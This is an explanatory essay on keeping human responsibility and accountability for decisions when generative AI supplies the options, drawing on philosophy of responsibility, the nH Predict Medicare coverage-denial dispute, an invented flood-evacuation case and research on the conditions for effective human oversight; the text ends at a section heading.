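# Keeping human responsibility for decisions when generative AI supplies the options

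## What responsibility, delegation and a human in the loop mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. A team making a decision can ask it what is happening in an unclear situation, or what to do about it, and get pages of well-written answers within seconds. Hospitals, insurers, government offices and military staffs have begun to work this way, usually with a person still signing the decision. The signature reassures people because it normally shows that someone considered the matter and chose. But when software has supplied both the account of the situation and the options, a person can sign without doing much considering or choosing. Whether that person has decided anything depends on what we mean by responsibility, accountability, delegation and a "human in the loop", which people confuse in everyday speech.

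### Responsibility and accountability

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, a duty that came with the post. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. He always held the winter storms responsible, and storms can be responsible in this causal sense, although they cannot be tried in court. The courts found the captain legally responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he is also morally responsible for the deaths.

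*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems. The table lists its four senses of responsibility, with a plain question for each. The questions follow the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, gives a similar list.

| Sense | The question it answers | Can an AI system bear it? |
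|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made this happen? | Yes, as one cause among others |
| Role | Whose job or duty was it to do something about this? | It can have tasks, but no moral or legal duties |
| Legal | Who is liable for this? | No, because no legal system treats it as a person |
| Moral | Whose doing was this, and who deserves blame for it? | No, because it cannot choose to act otherwise |

Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the last two answers rest on assumptions, though most lawyers and philosophers in the field share them. Causal responsibility requires very little. On the test they adopt, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Both a faulty map and the officer who relied on it can pass that test. Causing a harm is therefore necessary for legal or moral responsibility for it, but never enough to establish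 either. People easily forget this, and NHS England's patient safety guidance advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers take it to imply blame.

Moral responsibility also requires that the person had a real choice and some understanding of what would follow. This is the kind of responsibility at stake when a team makes decisions with AI. The person responsible for a decision is the one whose judgement settled it and whom others can fairly praise or blame for it.

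Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor, who gives an account after the fact, and a "forum", which can question and judge the actor. The forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens includes consequences in the definition because, without the possibility of them, the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into much the same steps and allows for rewards as well as penalties.

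An office that publishes every request its staff typed into an AI system is transparent, but it becomes accountable only once a particular body can call in the person who signed and press them for reasons. Some of the confusion between "responsibility" and "accountability" is linguistic. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, among other languages, do not yet distinguish the two. Usage also varies within English. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean that someone deserves blame, whether or not any forum ever meets.

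The person who answers for a decision is not always the person who made it. A minister answers to parliament for choices that officials made without her knowledge, and an adviser whose judgement settled a question may never have to answer to anyone for it.

### Using AI's output and delegating to it

A person can use an AI system's output to inform their own judgement or to replace it. Delegating a question to an AI system means letting the system settle it, so that its answer stands unless someone objects. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, draw the distinction by what the user does with the output. They call it delegation when someone adopts an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives or little deliberation. Asking a chatbot for background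 information is not necessarily delegation, but acting on its answer may be.

Under this definition, people can delegate without announcing it or even noticing. The definition also covers more than final choices. If a team accepts an AI system's account of what the problem is, it has delegated that question, even if it then argues hard about the remedy.

In a literature review, the same AI tool can support a researcher's analysis or replace it. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) describes the traditional work, in which the reader evaluates search results, groups the papers into themes, compares their definitions and methods, and revises the grouping as new papers come in. A ready-made AI synthesis reduces this to judging whether the output is plausible. Suppose two researchers request the same synthesis of the same 40 papers.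 One has already grouped the papers herself, so she looks for places where the software's themes differ from hers, opens those papers, and moves some of them. The other reads the synthesis, finds nothing odd and puts it into his report. The finished pages might look similar, and a colleague cannot easily tell which researcher used AI as a tool for analysis and which used it as a substitute. Guan and Rieh think this uncertainty erodes trust within teams. One of the principles they propose for such software provides a fair test, which is whether a person can explain how they reached their understanding. The first researcher can, because she grouped the papers herself, but the second can report only that the text seemed right.

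The kind of help someone asks an AI system for does not settle whether they have delegated the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, distinguishes between consulting an AI system, having it draft something, and having it act on one's behalf. Having it act looks most like delegation, but the paper also cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept the final approval.

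Writers on AI disagree about what people transfer when they delegate to a machine. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating is more than splitting up a task, and they define it to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Porter and colleagues would reject part of that definition where the recipient is software. They consider it illegitimate to talk of transferring moral duties or moral responsibility to an AI system, and they think companies or officials can use such talk to evade their own. Some of the difference arises because the definition by Tomašev and colleagues also has to cover delegation to people, but Porter and colleagues have the stronger argument about software. An organisation can give software a task and accept its answer, but it cannot hold the software accountable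 for the result, so people remain accountable whether or not anyone has worked out which people.

Delegation is not a fault in itself. People have always relied on doctors, lawyers and reference books, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno grant that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford an expert. They also concede that research has not yet shown how common delegation in their strong sense is, since most studies record what people intend or report and few observe what they do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, examines when it is rational to defer to an AI system, particularly one more accurate than human experts. It treats the system's output as one part of a person's total evidence, so someone who defers in this way gives the output great weight but still has to consider the other evidence.

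### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations that worry about delegation usually promise to keep a human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that, under US nuclear policy, executive agencies may not use AI meant to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. DiNapoli adds that the phrase generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement", which does not specify how much.

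The most precise definitions come from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as human-in-the-loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and as human-on-the-loop if it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. Civilian usage is looser. *Human Agency and Oversight* gives the definitions of the European Union's expert group on AI, which took "in the loop" to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system. The group remarked that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" meant that people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. Machine-learning engineers use "in the loop" even more loosely, to include people who label data or give feedback for training.

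The weapons definitions carry over best to decisions in an organisation. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. An on-the-loop arrangement is therefore delegation by design, because the output takes effect even if the person does nothing.

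A human in the loop can do quite different kinds of work. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a scale of control over weapons that they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks, and a person can only override it. The second and third levels both have a human in the loop, but choosing among several targets requires the person to compare them, while approving one requires only that the person has no objection. Human Rights Watch saw that oversight can also weaken further down the scale, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

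Approval is also vulnerable to automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay alert to this bias, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Reviewers may also rely on a machine too little. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno recall decades of research in which people under-used automation or dropped it after seeing it make a mistake.

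### Sensemaking, and what generative AI changes

In many decisions, people first have to work out what is going on, well enough to act. The organisational scholar Karl Weick (1936–2026) called this sensemaking. Most research on automation bias leaves it out, because it assumes that the question is already clear. On Weick's account, people in an ambiguous situation build a plausible picture from the cues they happen to notice, rather than waiting for an accurate one. They act on that picture, and their actions change what they see next. In Butcher's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, Sally Maitlis of the University of Oxford gives the early weeks of Covid-19 as an example. Whether governments treated the virus as flu-like, airborne or containable shaped the measures they took, and those measures shaped what they could then observe of its spread. People need a plausible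 account before they can act, but it is also dangerous, because the first one they find relieves their anxiety and can make them ignore whatever does not fit.

Such an account acts as a frame that determines which facts matter, what the problem is and what would count as a good outcome. Weick's subjects had to build their frames from the situation they faced, whereas generative AI can supply a complete frame before anyone has examined the situation.

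Klenk (2025) explains in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that older AI systems classified inputs or estimated probabilities, whereas generative systems learn the structure of human-made material and produce new samples of it. This changes the reviewer's job. Someone overseeing a conventional system checked whether a single output, such as a risk score, was correct. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of a generative system faces long, open-ended text that often has no single correct answer to check against and may contain hallucinations, which are invented content presented as fact. Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of checking as a property of the task, which they call verifiability. They note that a mathematical proof is easy to check, while open-ended research requires either great trust or expensive human labour.

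Generated text also reads as finished, with few of the signs of doubt found in a colleague's rough draft. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took the fluency of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as signs of accuracy. Klenk adds that conversational systems encourage people to treat them as collaborators whose "judgments" deserve deference, and that this affects even users who know that the software understands nothing. In his view, this can make it harder to see who is responsible, but it does not remove anyone's responsibility.

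An option is an explanation or course of action that a team could adopt. It is plausible if it reads as reasonable, whether or not it would hold up when checked. Before generative AI, a team had to work to produce plausible options, and learned something about them by doing so. Now it can get dozens at once without learning anything about them.

### Thirty plans and ninety minutes

In an invented case, heavy rain has swollen the river above a town, and the town's flood-response team has 90 minutes to choose an evacuation plan before water covers the low roads that the buses need. The team's five members are its head, a hydrologist, a police officer who knows the roads, a transport officer with the buses and drivers, and a social-care officer who keeps the list of residents who cannot leave home unaided. They have given a generative AI tool the forecast, a street map and the list of shelters.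 One of them types a request, and within a minute the tool offers 30 plans.

The plans differ in which districts leave first, which roads the buses take and which shelters fill up. Each comes with a timetable and a paragraph of reasons, and could pass for the work of an experienced planner. Several may be excellent, but one may send buses over a bridge that closed last week. Nobody can look up the right answer, and nobody will learn it afterwards either, because the town will evacuate only once and the cell can only guess how the other 29 plans would have gone.

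The town's rules require a person to sign any plan before it goes out, so there is a human in the loop. The rules do not specify whether that person must compare the plans before signing or need only read the one at the top of the list. Dividing ninety minutes equally among 30 plans would allow three minutes for each and leave no time to watch the river.

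## How a person in the loop can be answerable without deciding

People often have to answer for decisions that they approved but did not really make, and this can happen without anyone planning it. Reviewers may have too little time for each case, or managers may reward them for agreeing with the machine. Each approval may rest on the one before it, or the system may already have defined what is being decided. All of this appears in a dispute over American health insurance involving nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports the company's statement that nH Predict is not generative AI. Its main output is a number, which ought to be easier to question than pages of fluent argument, but former staff describe a process in which people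 usually followed the number.

### The 16.6-day estimate

In June 2019 Frances Walter, 85, from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run form of the US public health insurance for older people. An algorithm called nH Predict compared her with similar patients in a database of 6 million and estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes for that month recorded pain at the top of the scale, according to *Finalist*, a collection of articles for the medical news outlet STAT (Ross and Herman, 2023). She could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

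A human in the loop, a medical director at NaviHealth, reviewed Walter's case. The insurer had hired NaviHealth, which ran nH Predict, to manage its nursing-home care. Two days before the denial, the director wrote that Walter had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's criteria, and cited the 16.6-day estimate in support. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that it owed Walter for more than three weeks of care. While she fought the denial, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money.

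The medical director's note does not prove that the estimate determined the decision. The physician could have reached a mistaken view from the records and then added the estimate as support, or could have started from the estimate and looked for reasons to agree with it. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it used the tool only to help families and care providers plan, not to make coverage determinations.

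### Too little time for each case

A reviewer's capacity is the number of outputs they can check independently in the time available. One NaviHealth case manager whom Ross and Herman observed had 27 patients, and in one recent week had 40. In a 40-hour week, that leaves between an hour and an hour and a half per patient, including time to gather records, attend meetings and speak to the patient or the family. The manager immediately doubted the program's estimate of a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. But accepting the estimate required no extra work, while assembling the evidence for a longer stay would have taken time the manager did not have.

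The physicians above the case managers may have had the same problem. In 2021 staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

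In a more extreme case, plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. If the allegation is true, those doctors put their names to denials without reading the medical files, since nobody can read a file in a second.

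### Targets that reward agreement

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 NaviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. The company measured this across all of a manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted a total of 100 days to ten patients, they could stay for no more than 101 days between them.

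A manager with 27 patients, each with an estimated stay of 17 days, would have 459 projected days. The 3 per cent target would allow about 14 extra days across the group, and the 1 per cent target fewer than five. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would use up the entire allowance under the 1 per cent target. Because the total included patients who went home early or returned to hospital, their unused days could offset someone else's longer stay. Even so, the manager could not have treated the estimates as rough guides for many patients at once and still met the target.

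A target like this leaves a case manager free to disagree in any one case, but a case manager who disagrees often can be punished for it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth had fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She also recalled that when a man recovering from knee surgery could not yet climb the stairs at home, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. But she did not think Medicare's rules supported a longer stay for him, so not every refusal she disliked was wrong.

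NaviHealth confirmed the 1 per cent target but said it was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone. Former managers said supervisors cared about little else. The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence of how hard supervisors pressed it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. The target also cannot explain what happened to Walter, whose insurer cut off payment about three years before the earliest target in the documents.

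### Approvals that rely on one another

NaviHealth's process had several human steps. A case manager entered the patient's details, ran the algorithm, gathered the records and either approved more care or recommended a denial. A physician then made the final decision. A patient who objected could appeal to an outside contractor, and eventually to a judge.

Review by more than one person is thorough only if they judge the case separately. Suppose each of two reviewers would catch 70 per cent of wrong denials. If they work independently, nine wrong denials in every hundred get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first, 30 do, although the file still shows two approvals. NaviHealth's reviewers had also seen the same estimate before they started. The company told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date. The estimate therefore influenced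 when people looked at a case as well as what they looked for.

The arrangement also lets each person regard someone else as the one who decided, since everyone in the chain can truthfully say that another person looked at the case. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger because a physician made the final decision. But the physician depended on a file that case managers had assembled.

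Appeals gave patients a more independent check, but only if they had the strength to ask for it. One former case manager said that after a patient won, a supervisor told her to request new records immediately so that the company could begin another review, which nearly always ended in another denial. NaviHealth replied that repeated denials can have good reasons, such as when whatever had kept the patient from going home has been resolved.

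### What the insurer says

UnitedHealth rejects this account of its reviews. The *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in a Minnesota class action, summarises both sides' positions. The plaintiffs, former patients and the estates of patients, say the company forced nurses and physicians to follow nH Predict precisely. The company says that "physician medical directors, not AI", made the decisions. Neither Walter nor her insurer is a party to the case.

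According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. When they cannot establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. These physicians have had eight to twelve weeks of training and review each patient's clinical information individually. There are about 16 coordinators for every physician, but this ratio does not show how rushed the physicians are, because the coordinators settle many cases by approving them.

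If the physicians work as the company describes, they do decide. Some evidence supports that description. A rehabilitation doctor in California told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth's physicians seemed to know little about his patients and were usually adversarial. But he also said he often persuaded them to change their minds, which would have been harder if they were merely passing on a machine's answer.

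The courts have not settled who is right. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two contract claims proceed, which are based on the insurer's written promise that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. At that stage he had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) again left open whether the company uses nH Predict to determine coverage. But it required the company to hand over coordinators' and medical directors' performance and disciplinary records, and documents about whether it designed the program to supplant physicians' decisions. In the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge allowed the company to amend its answer on 1 September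 and extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts, so a trial is still some way off.

Two often cited statistics about the case are weaker evidence than they seem. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, but they also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and those patients probably have stronger cases than the rest. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but the company had changed both its reviewers and their software, so either or both could have caused the increase. Better evidence would be how often physicians departed from the estimate and how long they spent on a file when they agreed with it. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it did not even know its denial rates.

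### A frame that came with the system

A reviewer with plenty of time and no targets could still leave the most important judgement to the system. Medicare pays for a nursing home if a patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a nursing home can provide. nH Predict instead estimates how long similar patients stayed. The physician Ziad Obermeyer told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not a biological variable. It also depends on whether patients have family to help them, a home they can get around in and enough money to pay for more care. Some earlier patients may have left because they could not afford to stay, which would shorten the estimates for others.

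A reviewer who starts from the estimate asks why this patient should need longer than the others did. In one training document, NaviHealth told case managers to ask something similar of nursing homes that resisted a discharge: "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence. But the question makes the average stay the default and requires the patient's side to justify a longer one, and Medicare's criteria do neither of these things.

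In *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, the independent researcher Walton (2026) argues that a person can control a decision without being its author. His example is a recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist from an AI system that the firm trained on its own hiring records to predict who would be a "high performer". The recruiter can override the ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. Yet she never considered what the system counts as high performance, or whether the firm ought to be hiring for it. On Walton's account, authoring the decision would mean exercising judgement over the system's aims, the standards for its output, how that output is checked, whether it is accepted, and the final form of the decision.

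Walton thinks good systems make the problem worse, because a long record of correct answers makes it reasonable to stop checking. He compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. A component performed outside its tested limits on earlier flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the risk was acceptable. Long reliance on a system can also erode the skills people need to judge a case without it.

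Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional's judgement and neglects whether the person subject to it can question the terms. Those terms may be set before anyone chooses, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Patients cannot argue that an estimate measures the wrong thing if they have never heard of it. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients, told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said that it routinely shared the findings with patients and doctors, if not the report itself.

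One objection is that people have always inherited their frames. Doctors use diagnostic categories they did not invent, and caseworkers fill in forms someone else designed. Medicare's criteria are a frame that no NaviHealth physician wrote. Walton concedes that an old-fashioned statistical formula can carry an unexamined frame as well as a generative system can. If responsibility required people to build their own frames, hardly anyone would be responsible for their decisions.

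People can question some inherited frames more easily than others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) observes that a manager who delegates to a person can ask whether that person understands why something matters, and correct them if they don't. Colleagues also absorb an organisation's purposes through training and shared work. An AI system has no such background, and a conversation with it may not change how it treats the next case. A form cannot answer questions, but it usually has an owner who can revise it, and it stays the same long enough for people to notice its faults. NaviHealth, by contrast, declined to say exactly where the data behind its estimates came from.

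Generative AI lacks some of the protection that a form offers. It can produce a new frame for each request, so perhaps nobody has examined that frame, and a slightly different request might have produced another. In the flood example, all 30 plans might treat the evacuation as a matter of getting buses through the water, while the social-care officer might have begun with the residents who cannot reach a bus. Unlike a form, generative AI also lets a team easily ask for a different frame, provided someone realises that other frames are possible.

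A modest version of Walton's argument survives the objection. A person can be responsible for a decision without having invented its frame, as long as someone set that frame and can defend it, and the person deciding considered whether it fits the case. Walton allows for this, because he accepts that an institution can set the frame and asks whether anyone reconsidered it in the case at hand.

### Who takes the blame

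When such an arrangement fails, the nearest person may take all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the operators took much of the blame even though an indicator light had misled them. The light showed that a signal to close had been sent to a valve, but the valve was still open.

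The nH Predict case fits this pattern only in part. Patients' relatives screamed at Lynch, who could not have approved a longer stay without endangering her job, but the plaintiffs sued the companies, not their staff. The physicians' signatures are still central to the company's defence, so a signature can protect an organisation even if nobody blames the person who signed.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with the evidence on how people perform as overseers. He found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. He thinks the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all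 and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

US Medicare officials have adopted a rule of the kind that worries Green. They told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care on that prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The rule gives patients grounds to complain if nobody reassesses them. But a hurried clinician who reads the estimate and agrees with it may appear to have complied. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly where regulators check that a review took place but not whether the reviewer had the information, time and freedom to reach a different answer.

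Experiments on blame suggest that professionals have a self-interested reason to agree with a machine. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

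Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a stronger effect in 2025, when they asked mock jurors about radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a case of bleeding in the brain, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with half if the system had missed it too. Overruling an AI system that turns out to be right is therefore risky, and a radiologist who fears a lawsuit might reasonably defer to it even when she has doubts.

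Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, participants blamed the human more than the machine, much as Elish would expect. All three studies used short invented cases with one recommendation or one action to judge, so they do not show how observers would treat someone who chose among thirty generated plans.

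### Whether anyone is responsible

Philosophers disagree about whether AI can leave nobody responsible for a harm. In his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias argued that it can. We normally hold makers and operators responsible for what machines do because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may change its own rules while in use, so that nobody could have foreseen its behaviour. Matthias concluded that blaming the maker or operator would then be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

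The argument depends on its claim about control, and that claim fits the nH Predict case badly. People chose to have the program predict length of stay, told case managers how to use the estimates and set the 1 per cent target. They could have foreseen that the target would discourage longer stays. Even if the program's workings are obscure, the decisions about how to use it were ordinary management ones.

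In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the debate about responsibility for AI has treated several problems as one. They describe a gap in culpability, where no one can fairly be blamed, and a gap in moral accountability, where people can no longer explain their own or others' actions. A gap in public accountability leaves citizens unable to get an explanation from officials. The last gap is in active responsibility, where people do not know their duties towards others or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. They trace these gaps to organisations and laws as well as to machines that learn.

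These distinctions are more useful for Walter's case than the single gap that Matthias described. Many people could be blamed, so culpability may not be missing. Her physician reviewer might have struggled to give reasons that did not rely on the estimate, which would be a failure of moral accountability. A case manager who knows that a patient needs more time, but also that asking for it will have consequences for her, has less motive to do her duty, and blaming someone afterwards would not restore it.

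In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view to Matthias, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. Developers, managers, purchasers and users may all bear responsibility for the same harm, and the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, develop a form of responsibility that helps explain how this is possible. In their account of AI agents, people who deploy a system owe an explanation to those it harms, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This "strict moral answerability" is a duty to respond and give reasons, and it does not imply that the person deserves blame.

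Kiener's view makes it harder for an organisation to claim that nobody was responsible for a harm. It also fits the nH Predict case better than Matthias's view does, since the executives who set the targets had more opportunity to take precautions than the case managers under them. But many people can be answerable for a decision that none of them made. The developers never saw Walter, the insurer relied on NaviHealth, and the physician may have relied on the estimate. They might all owe her an explanation, though possibly none of them had judged for themselves whether she could go home.

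## Naming the person who decides and checking that they can

A team can avoid decisions that nobody really made by naming a decision owner before work starts. This person chooses, has the authority to choose otherwise, and answers for the choice. The team should then check that the owner will have the time, information and power to decide, because naming someone does not provide these.

### One owner for each question

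The team first writes down what it has to decide and by when. One person can own a question like "which evacuation plan do we issue by half past three?", but "flood response" is too broad. The team then names one person to decide, rather than a committee, because people who share an approval can each believe that someone else is deciding, as NaviHealth's case managers and physicians could.

In the flood team, the head owns the choice of plan. The police officer might own a narrower question, such as whether the buses can use a particular bridge. Each owner can take advice from everyone else. The team also writes down what the owner may do besides accepting the AI system's suggestion. The head might be allowed to combine two plans, reject all 30, or evacuate the most exposed district at once and decide on the others later.

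A person named as the owner of a decision may be blamed for something she could not control. The team should therefore check that the role gives her enough control before it records her name, and she should be free to decline if it does not. Naming an owner does not release anyone else from responsibility.

Baum and colleagues distinguish a role that someone actually occupies from one that an organisation has only assigned. A simple way to tell them apart is a rehearsal in which the owner's colleagues give her an AI recommendation from a past case and ask her to reject it. They note whether the rejection stops the action, how long that takes and who else has to agree. They may find that the approval screen has no button for rejecting anything, or that rejections go to a mailbox nobody reads at weekends. Spatola (2026) makes a similar argument about US public agencies in *AI Efficiency Can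 Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He thinks policymakers risk assuming that a person who is present is also exercising judgement, and he wants officials to be able to override a system in practice as well as on paper.

### Four conditions for deciding

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define when human oversight of a risky AI system is effective, taking its main purpose to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to). The table turns each condition into a question for a decision owner and gives a sign that the condition is missing.

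| Condition | Question for the decision owner | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | If you reject the AI system's suggestion, what happens next? | The suggestion takes effect anyway, or nobody knows who would act on a rejection |
| Epistemic access | How would you find out that the suggestion is wrong, and could you do so in time? | The owner can only repeat the reasons that the system gave |
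| Self-control | Will you be alert enough to make up your own mind and act on it? | The owner is exhausted, or the job is so dull that her attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | What would disagreeing with the system cost you? | Targets or extra paperwork make agreement the safer choice |

A person has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing admissions software may only need to be able to disregard its assessment and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. An option still counts if using it has serious drawbacks, as with a stop button that halts an entire production line.

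People who lose causal power may try to recover it in ways nobody intended. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of loan officers whose job had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants its decision. The officers began manipulating the data to influence the outcome.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The owner needs to understand roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge can be imperfect, but when the options are generated, she needs a source of information other than the options themselves. If a well-written plan relies on a bridge that closed last week, the head of the flood team cannot learn of the closure from the plan, but she could find out in seconds by calling the police officer.

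A person has self-control if they can choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Drugs, illness, lack of sleep or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. They accept that a split-second choice can be a real decision, as when someone hits the stop button just before a robot injures a worker.

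A person can have causal power, epistemic access and self-control and still do the job badly on purpose, so fitting intentions are also needed. In one of their examples, a racist who oversees university admissions overrides the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He meets the other three conditions and so is morally responsible for what he does, but his oversight is worthless. Ordinary conflicts of role can also weaken oversight, though less severely. A recruitment manager may have to check a hiring system for unfairness while inviting only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

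Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder the four conditions. Training can strengthen all four conditions. Time pressure can leave a person without the knowledge they need, and even without power if they have only a moment to override a decision. Accountability can help or hinder. People who expect to explain their decisions usually pay closer attention, but if they must file a report each time they override the system, they may let a doubtful output pass. An organisation can reduce that temptation by asking the owner for reasons whether they accept the output or override it.

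The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to test how some of these factors affect them. They also leave open how fully each condition must be met. A person might meet all four when she makes one decision a week but not when she makes 50 a day, or on her first day but not six months later. Spatola reports that people who used systems designed to give direct answers relied on them more over time, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The person who decides has to pass the test before work starts, and the team will therefore have to repeat it later.

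### When the system leaves one option

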